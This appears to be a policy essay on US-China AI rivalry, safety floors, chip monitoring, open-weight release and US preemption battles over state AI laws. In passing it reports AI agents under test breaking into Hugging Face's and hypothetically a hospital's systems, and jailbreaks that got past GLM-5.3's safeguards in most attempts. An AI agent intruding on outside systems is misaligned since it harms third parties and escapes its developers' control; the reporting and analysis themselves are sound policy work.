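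Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts these models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no defenders. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across five areas.

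All these figures compare models that outsiders can use. American developers have stronger unreleased models, and a laboratory may have reached a given score months before it released anything. Chinese developers may hold models back too. Most of the estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones, and would miss a closed Chinese model that was better than Kimi.

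The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers train their models on material resembling the public questions. A model can also be strong in general but weak in one dangerous skill. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2 per cent for hacking ability, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. Kimi K3's score is uncertain because CAISI based it on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

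### How much time a floor can cost

In the race model, an outsider stays behind as long as its gap is at least e times the safety work that the floor requires, where e is enmity. The longest safe requirement is therefore

gap ÷ e.

With an enmity of 0.8, a gap of 93 days allows 116 days of required safety work. The requirement can be slightly longer than the gap because an outsider could win only by doing very little safety work of its own, at most 23 days. If complete safety takes 300 days, 23 days of work would leave a 92 per cent chance of disaster, which would make winning hardly worth it even to a reckless developer.

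| Estimate | Models and abilities | Gap | Longest requirement at an enmity of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general abilities | 93 days | 3.8 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight models, general abilities | 4 months | 5 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months | 5 to 8.8 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months | 7.5 to 8.8 months |
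| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five areas | 8 months | 10 months |

The two months of tests in the earlier examples would fit within any of these limits. But the race model describes a single contest, while real developers release one model after another, and a rule that delays each model shrinks the lead every time. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait before using it for research sets a laboratory back 30 days. A Chinese rival that was 93 days behind and not bound by any such rule would overtake the leader at the fourth model, or at the fifth if the wait were 60 days. If each new model quadrupled the speed of research, the setback from a 90-day wait would be about 68 days, and the rival would overtake the leader at the second model.

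According to Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 about 12 weeks apart. At that pace, four models could come out in less than a year. This is the strongest reason to doubt that one country can keep a serious speed limit on its own for long.

The calculation assumes that the rival's progress does not depend on the leader's. But followers copy published methods and train their models on the leader's outputs, so slowing the leader probably slows them too. If half of the delay passed through to the Chinese developer, the 90-day wait would shorten the lead by only 15 days per model, and the Chinese developer would overtake the leader at the seventh model. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows the real fraction.

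### Whether the race is as close as people describe it

Several facts support the view that the best Chinese models are very close to the best American ones. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October on another index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (both 53) and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reports that analysts suggested in July that the previous Kimi could narrow the gap to weeks. The American lead has been shrinking for some time. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a ranking based on users' preferences in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025.

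The United States, however, has far more of the resources that the next model will need. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. According to figures Abiri cites, American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion for Chinese ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) questions the assumption that China is sure to catch up. It forecasts that the long-term course of open models will depend more on economics than on ability, since attracting further investment takes revenue.

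The evidence is consistent with a race that is close in public products but less close in computing, hacking and probably unreleased models. The three-month figure is therefore more suitable for a regulator worried about sales, while six months is closer for a rule about cyberattacks.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks a close race is a poor reason to have no rules. He argues that a country would be giving up lasting safety for a lead that may last only months, a trade he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". The usual reply is that a few months could be decisive if AI starts to build its own successors, because a three-month lead contains more progress when research moves faster. Amodei makes a related point when he rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. The reply is a good argument against long unilateral delays, but a weak one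 against requirements that delay developers by a few weeks.

### Conditions for selling in a large market

A government can apply its minimum safety standards to foreign developers without anyone's agreement by making safety work a condition of selling in its territory. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer has to appoint a representative in the EU before it offers the model there.

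A rule of this kind equalises the cost of the tests but not the timing of release. Suppose laboratory C, in a country without binding safety standards, earns $100 million a month worldwide, including $10 million from Europe. It can release its model at home on day 0, run the European tests over the next two months, and enter Europe on day 60. By then it has earned $180 million outside Europe and has been using the new model for its own research for two months.

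The EU could close this gap by refusing any model that its developer had released anywhere before finishing the tests. If a model sells for 12 months, complying would cost C $220 million in delayed sales and testing, while leaving Europe would cost it $120 million in lost sales, so C would leave. It would comply only if the countries applying the rule brought in more than about 18 per cent of its revenue. The rule would therefore work much better if several large markets adopted it together.

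Conditions on market access matter more if Interconnects is right about revenue, because losing rich customers would also slow C's next model. The American and European markets are valuable to Moonshot, which sells Kimi K3.1 Pro in dollars at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. But a developer with state funding or a very large home market can do without them. Conditions on sales also do little about a model that its developer never sells.

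### Approving each other's rules

Countries with similar minimum standards can agree to accept each other's approvals, as the EU and the United States do with inspections of drug factories. This arrangement, called mutual recognition, saves developers from paying for the same tests twice and gives each country a reason to care how well the others inspect. The danger is that developers will apply wherever approval is easiest. If one country takes 30 days to approve a model and another takes 90, developers will go to the first, and both countries will in effect have the weaker standard.

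In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that an international organisation should check governments instead of companies. It would certify each country whose laws and enforcement met agreed minimum standards. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to them. The proposal borrows from civil aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering rules, where international bodies already assess how well governments supervise their industries.

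Certification appeals to a developer that fears foreign rivals for two reasons. Each government inspects its own laboratories, so no foreign official needs to see their secrets. A country that stays out also loses trade and access to chips, which gives it a reason to join even if it does not care about safety. Oatley and Nabors's account of the Basel accord suggests that such pressure may work better than persuasion.

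Certification would be hard to enforce against a powerful country that fails to meet the standards. An organisation that depends on American and Chinese support would find it very difficult to declare either one uncertified, and its members would find it costly to stop trading with them. The EU has faced a similar problem with personal data, which companies may send freely only to countries whose protection it considers adequate. Its highest court struck down arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, and each time the two sides negotiated another. Certification would also leave out military projects, since the proposal concerns civilian AI.

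### Controls on chips

Export controls can widen the leading country's lead by keeping rivals from buying enough advanced chips. The leading country can then impose a longer safety requirement without being overtaken. The seven-month floor in the worked example would fail against a rival three months behind, but it would hold if controls widened the gap to six months.

Abiri doubts that they can do this for long. Chinese companies responded to the controls by stockpiling chips, renting computing from cloud providers and developing their own technology. DeepSeek trained a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 on export-restricted H800 chips for a reported $6 million, although total development probably cost much more. He also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that the controls had hindered innovation. The affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents.

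That study is weak evidence about AI models. A firm may spend more on research because it has lost a cheaper way of getting chips, and a patent does not show that its chips are as good as the ones it can no longer buy. Judging the controls would require knowing how China would have done if it could buy whatever it wanted, which nobody can observe. The imbalance in computing capacity suggests that the controls, together with American spending, still leave Chinese developers short of chips.

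The effect of export controls on diplomacy is a more serious problem. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety without loosening the controls. According to Abiri, Chinese officials warn against any framework that might contain their country's AI progress. China might accept common minimum standards if the United States relaxed some controls in return, but that would shrink the American lead, which would protect the standards if China later broke the agreement. The controls also become less useful in negotiations as Chinese chip factories improve.

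### A treaty with inspectors

A treaty could set the same minimum standards for both countries, provided each could tell whether the other was complying. Arms control has some precedents for this kind of monitoring. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors spent 13 years watching the gate of a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors watched one in Utah.

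A model is a file, which is easier to hide than a missile, so inspectors would probably have to monitor the chips. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* outlines a way to do this. Each advanced chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights it held. Developers would keep enough information about their training runs to explain those records, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect a large number.

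Inspectors need to check only a small sample of a country's chips. If a country has declared a million chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run, inspectors who examine 300 chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. The method fails if the country has undeclared chips or can alter the records.

Detecting violations quickly matters as much as detecting them accurately. If inspectors came every 90 days, a country that started cheating just after a visit could train freely for three months. That is nearly the whole gap that Raschka measured, so the leading country might learn of the breach only after losing its lead. Monthly visits would limit the loss to about a third of the lead.

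Inspectors could establish from chips how much computing a training run used and when it took place, but not whether the developer had been careful. Even with Anthropic's full risk report, METR's evaluators could not confidently rule out misalignment, and a Chinese inspector in San Francisco would see far less. A treaty is therefore much easier to verify if it limits the size or timing of training than if it requires good safety work. A common waiting period suits a treaty well because both sides only have to agree on when training ended.

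### What open-weight release does to these measures

When a developer sells access to a closed model, it can monitor use, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. Anyone can remove the safeguards, and copies keep circulating on private computers.

| Measure | How open weights weaken it | What could help |
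|---|---|---|
| Conditions for selling | Users can download the model without the developer selling them anything | Bind cloud companies that host the model |
| Certifying countries | People in a certified country can run a model from an uncertified one | Make members restrict commercial hosting |
| Chip controls | A foreign developer can adapt a published model with far less computing than training its own would take | Test models before anyone publishes the weights |
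| Treaty with inspectors | One forbidden release puts the model beyond recall | Inspect before release, and act on large runs early |

Applying the standards to hosts would reach most businesses, since few own enough chips to run a very large model. It would do little to stop a criminal group that rents computing under a false name. Hacking with such models already costs little. In AISI's tests, an attempt at the simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

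A national ban on releasing weights would achieve little while foreign developers kept publishing theirs. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind the closed leaders on Raschka's measure, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. Stopping Amazon from publishing Ergo would keep few abilities out of circulation, and Ergo's users would move to Moonshot's models. The ban would start to matter if an American developer wanted to publish a model better than the best Chinese one.

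AISI notes that open weights also have benefits. Organisations can run a model without sending their data to its developer, and researchers can study its internal workings. A minimum standard that covers only models with dangerous abilities would preserve most of these benefits.

Minimum safety standards at home still give defenders time, even when they cannot stop a release abroad. When Anthropic found in April that Claude Mythos Preview could build complete cyberattacks, it gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. GLM-5.3, which has similar skills, arrived about five months later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in Anthropic's tests. The same attacks failed against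 Anthropic's safeguarded models.

### What China requires of its developers

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A company that offers such a service to the public must register its algorithms, undergo security assessments and keep the output in line with "core socialist values". The government dropped the draft's requirements for a blanket licence and for all output to be accurate, which Abiri presents as an effort to avoid slowing the industry. The measures cover only services for the public, so a developer can use a model internally without complying with them.

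A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 is more specific than anything in the American laws. Under it, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer. The risks it lists are mainly political content, discrimination, and breaches of commercial and personal rights. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated the same month, does cover loss of control and help with weapons, but compliance is voluntary.

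Chinese developers must spend time and money complying with these rules before a launch, so they already carry part of the burden that American companies fear carrying alone. But that effort mostly serves political control, and a laboratory could meet all of the requirements without testing whether its model would evade its operators.

The Chinese company Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. In December that year, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to set up safety teams and test their models. In August 2026, Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly done this before. Zhipu said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added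 systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

Anthropic's findings suggest that these protections did not hold once Zhipu published the model. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in saying so, but independent tests of the previous version also suggest weak protections. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks. Zhipu may not have broken its Seoul promise, because each signatory set its own limit on acceptable risk. A binding standard would have to replace those individual limits with a common one.

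### The agreements of September 2026

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Economic officials had already discussed sharing early warnings of AI threats, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports.

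The announcements do not define an incident or impose any duty on developers. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

A hotline could help governments handle AI incidents, but it would not remove the penalty for caution. If agents being tested by an American laboratory broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for an attack. With a working hotline, Washington could explain within hours what had happened and how to stop it. The hotline would not require developers in either country to slow down.

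Talks could help indirectly if they made each side less afraid of the other's success. In the race model, lowering enmity from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the amount of required safety work that a 93-day gap allows from 116 days to 186. Regular contact between officials might also produce a shared definition of a dangerous incident, which a later treaty would need. But such meetings have had modest results. Abiri observes that the only binding commitment in the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety, which both countries signed, was to meet again.

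### Whether only a joint project could end the race between countries

A Western joint project would not end the race, because China would remain outside it. Supporters of consolidation can argue that national laws don't reach foreign rivals, but that argument only favors a project that includes everyone. The safety of a Western project, like that of binding standards, would depend on the gap to the nearest Chinese developer. At the gap Raschka measured, either approach would allow 116 days of safety work.

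The project can do better only by increasing the lead. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling American computing would give it four to five times as much as the largest single developer. If this added four months to the lead of about three months, the project would have time for almost nine months of safety work. But Davidson and Hadshar expect that China might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal models. If that response cut the lead by five months, to two, the project would have time for less safety work than with the original lead.

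Computing capacity gives a rough idea of how much a Chinese merger could achieve. If the United States has 72 per cent of the world's computing capacity and its largest developer has a fifth to a quarter of that, the developer has 14 to 18 per cent of the world's total. All of China has about 10 per cent. A merged Chinese project would therefore come fairly close to the largest American company but would have only a seventh of the capacity of a merged American project. On computing alone, pooling favours the United States. The estimate ignores theft, better algorithms and the large share of chips that serve customers, which are where a frightened rival could catch up fastest.

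An international project that included China would bring in the main country otherwise outside it, but under MacAskill's plan China could join only later. If the United States and China both joined, each would need to know that the other was not running a secret project at home, which means tracking chips, inspecting data centres and responding quickly to a breach. A treaty on minimum safety standards would need the same measures. The project would also need agreement on votes, shares, staff and who holds the model weights.

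A joint project has two advantages over a safety floor. Its members would own the result together, so neither would gain much by beating the other, whereas a floor leaves two rivals who still want to win. Inspectors would also only have to confirm that nobody was training a large model elsewhere, while a floor that called for careful testing would require them to judge the quality of each country's work. A treaty could achieve much of this by sharing profits from AI and limiting the size and timing of training runs. Neither government has offered to do so, and the dialogue agreed in September is the only regular forum where they could start to discuss it.

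## Keeping the rules in force under lobbying and preemption

Neither the United States nor China has much reason to rely on the other's safety rules if the next government can cancel them. Developers within one country have the same problem, because a developer that spends money to comply with a rule recovers it over several years, and only if the rule still binds its rivals during that time.

### Why a rule has to last

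Suppose a law requires laboratories A and B to test every new model, and each releases a model every six months. Hiring outside testers costs $20 million per model. A laboratory can instead spend $60 million on its own tools and staff, which cut the cost of testing each model to $5 million. The investment saves $15 million per model, so it pays for itself after four models, or two years.

If A invests, B hires testers, and the legislature repeals the law after two models, A has spent $70 million and B $40 million. A is $30 million worse off than B because it expected the law to last. If the law covers eight models instead, A spends $100 million and B $160 million.

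In practice neither laboratory knows how long the law will last. If it covers the current model and has a chance q of still applying to each model after that, it will cover 1 ÷ (1 − q) models on average. Investing therefore pays when

$15 million ÷ (1 − q) > $60 million, that is, when q > 0.75.

If the chance is only 50 per cent, the law covers two models on average and neither laboratory invests. Both keep paying $20 million each time, and their complaints about the cost make repeal more likely.

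### State laws and the attempts to block them

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that rules for frontier AI belonged in federal law. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

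Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models turned out to be as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

The next threat to state AI laws came from Congress, where a large 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on them. This would have been federal preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium.

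President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. A state can also lose some federal broadband money if the administration considers its AI laws "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, as writing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Butler is right that the order cancels none by itself, but it works through lawsuits and the threat of losing money.

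That threat can matter before any judge decides a case. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, and Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying people. Butler's group said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, since Colorado had already postponed the original act in 2025. Whatever the reason, a developer that had prepared for the original testing duties lost part of its investment.

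In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a second way to override state laws without Congress. Its draft policy statement describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Butler's group replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. By the end of November, courts had not settled this theory or the task force's.

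The 2025 order also relies on the argument that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states. A 2023 Supreme Court decision suggests that the states have a reasonable chance of defeating this argument. The Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states. But that law regulated sales within California, and another state's rule on how a company trains a model in Texas might not fare as well.

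### The federal bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In early June, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A few days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

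Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill under which developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks much like those SB 53 requires. Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. In the earlier example, B gained $220 million by skipping two months of tests. Sixty days at the maximum fine would total $60 million, far more than California could impose, but B would still keep $160 million of its gain.

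In return, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use them. According to a document from Trahan's office, the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general would enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, responded that the draft turned the states' floor into a federal ceiling. Three years is also a long time at the current pace of AI progress. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right and holds, Anthropic's models would improve as much in that time as in six years at the earlier rate.

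On 23 July, the sponsors introduced the frontier safety part separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's duties, which depend on a developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. General laws, protections for children and rules for companies that use AI would remain in force.

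The FRONTIER Act moved slowly even after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September, with new language on keeping models contained. On 16 September, Representative Lori Trahan and nine colleagues from both parties urged House leaders to act on such "warning shots" before a catastrophe (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). A day later, Saxena (2026) noted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

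The Senate was no quicker. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. By the end of the month, News From The States, in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), expected Congress to pass nothing on AI before the elections except possibly a weak measure on electricity costs.

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaces the ban on new state duties with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but let states keep more protective ones. If the federal law required 30 days of testing, California 90 and Ohio 10, the minimum would be 30 days in Ohio and 90 in California. A developer that wanted to sell one model in both states would probably test for 90. Under the July version, a new California law could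 not have added to the federal requirements on the subjects the bill covered.

Comparing federal and state laws is harder when each is stricter in a different way. If the federal law requires 30 days of tests and an audit, and a state requires 60 days of tests but no audit, a court has to decide which is more protective. Congress could avoid much of that litigation by telling courts to compare the laws one duty at a time, so that a developer would have to complete both the 60 days of tests and the audit.

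### What the AI companies spent

Developers have a lot to gain from influencing these decisions. B saved and earned $220 million by skipping a single round of tests. That is nearly three times the $79 million that AI super PACs spent across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates.

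| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

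*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections. Using federal records, Sledge counts $21.3 million spent on the Bores race, slightly less than the total of Stan's figures.

Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the super PACs behind attacks on candidates like him aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The super PACs' money may have helped keep Bores out of Congress, but the district still chose someone with a similar position.

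The two groups mostly stayed out of close races in the general election, which received only 5 per cent of their direct spending, according to Sledge. Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Results like these are a poor measure of influence. Most Republicans backed by either group lost, but Republicans did badly overall. Spending can also gain influence without changing a result. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs give small sums to candidates who are sure to win, which rewards loyalty and improves the PACs' record. Much of the PACs' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring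 a bill like the RAISE Act has now seen an industry group spend $8 million against that act's sponsor, and another group spend nearly twice as much to defend him.

### What is law in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44. The firm expects AI to be near the top of the agenda in January, and it expects hearings and subpoenas on how developers test their models.

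A new majority does not guarantee a law. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute article, that any bill has to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everybody votes. Even with every Democrat in favor, up to 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators would have to join them. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate.

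| Measure | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Removed from the budget bill in July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365 | In force, with no ruling on whether it can defeat a state AI law |
| FTC statement on preemption | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026; full text of the revised version still to come |
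| Bipartisan Senate safety bill | Expected in September 2026, not law |
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Signed; New York's takes effect in January 2027 |

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to introduce it again, because bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January. For now, the only American laws that bind frontier developers on catastrophic risk are state laws, and the federal government has a task force to challenge state AI laws.

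### National rules, state rules and the charge of capture

The technology industry's case for one national standard is mainly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. The whole estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

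The number of state laws is also a poor guide to what a frontier developer faces. The three state laws on frontier safety share most of their definitions, and many other state AI laws cover subjects such as deepfakes or hiring. The association's argument is stronger when applied to future laws, because if twenty states each required different tests, developers would spend money on duplicates that made nobody safer. A national standard would also put A and B under the same rule wherever they worked, which is necessary to remove the penalty for caution. But the value of preemption depends on what replaces the state laws, and the 2025 moratorium would have blocked them without replacing them.

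People who want states to act first argue that Congress rarely acts. Carson says state lawmakers have been a backstop for the past two decades, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were regulating AI more, six months after the president warned them not to. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law this year although the CCIA asked him to veto it. But a single legislature can quickly weaken its own law, as Colorado's did, and one state has less power over a developer that can threaten to leave.

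David Sacks, Trump's adviser, objects on different grounds. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Economists use "regulatory capture" for regulation that comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Axios reported that Sacks also called Amodei's November outline regulatory capture. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

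The charge of self-interest is a reasonable suspicion, and one can test it by checking whom a particular rule would burden. A licence that costs every applicant $20 million favours large companies. A 60-to-90-day wait that applies only to significantly more capable frontier models falls mostly on the leaders, including Anthropic, and lets smaller developers catch up. Anthropic might still gain, because investors and customers who value caution would no longer have to pay extra for it. The charge also applies to the other side, since Leading the Future's donors, who include investors and an OpenAI executive, want federal law to remove state duties on companies they own or run.

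### Paying developers to be careful

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that governments should reward safety while the politics are against mandates. One idea is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which led drug companies to spend money they already had on treatments for rare diseases. Arbel thinks the same could work for AI laboratories, and notes that an OpenAI team promised a fifth of the company's computing got only 1 to 2 per cent.

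Arbel also suggests a tax credit, of perhaps 10 per cent, for customers who buy certified AI services. Foreign developers would have to meet the certification standard to benefit, just as foreign appliance makers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits. Careful companies could get priority in government purchasing and faster security clearances. A medal might also help. The Baldrige Award for quality comes with no cash, but one analysis estimated its benefits at about 820 times its costs.

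In the earlier example, A lost $120 million by testing for two months while B did not. A tax credit covering half the cost of the tests would give A back $10 million, but not its two months of sales or its lead. The credit for customers might do more, because A also lost a fifth of its later customers, worth $10 million a month, and a 10 per cent discount could bring some of them back. B would have to meet the same standard to get the discount. Neither incentive would stop a developer that valued being first above all else.

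Arbel accepts that officials may find it hard to tell safety research from ordinary research, since scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models get more capable. He doubts that developers would go to great lengths to misuse modest subsidies and proposes audits to catch those that did. He presents the incentives as a complement to mandates, because they could produce the methods that a later law would require. Incentives are also easier to pass than mandates, though not necessarily easier to keep in force. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981, repeatedly let it expire before renewing it, and made it permanent only in 2015.

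### What helps a rule survive

A federal statute is harder to undo than an executive order, which a president can revoke alone. President Biden's order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. Repealing a statute takes a vote of both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. The hurdles that make a federal AI law hard to pass in 2027 would therefore also make it hard to repeal. A state statute has less protection, because Congress can override it without the state's consent.

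Congress can set up the regulator as an independent agency, with several members serving fixed terms, to keep a new president from replacing them all at once. The FTC has this design, with five seats and no more than three members from one party. But Trump dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025, and the commission proposed its statement on preemption by a vote of 2 to 0. An office without its own statute, such as the US AI Safety Institute, is weaker still. The government has renamed the institute twice since 2023, and WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how its mission has changed.

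A regulator funded by fees on developers does not need Congress to approve its budget every year. If an agency employed 200 people at $400,000 each, six developers could cover the cost for about $13 million a year each, less than A pays for one round of tests. Congress could still cut the agency's funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, and although the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024, Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by nearly half the next year. An agency that depends on fees from six companies may also hesitate to close one of them.

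Companies that gain from enforcement can help keep rules in force. The economist Bruce Yandle compared lasting regulations to laws against Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the laws brought them customers. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), found that reforms last when companies invest on the assumption that the reforms will stay. After deregulation, for example, airlines rebuilt their networks, and Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which might have brought the old rules back.

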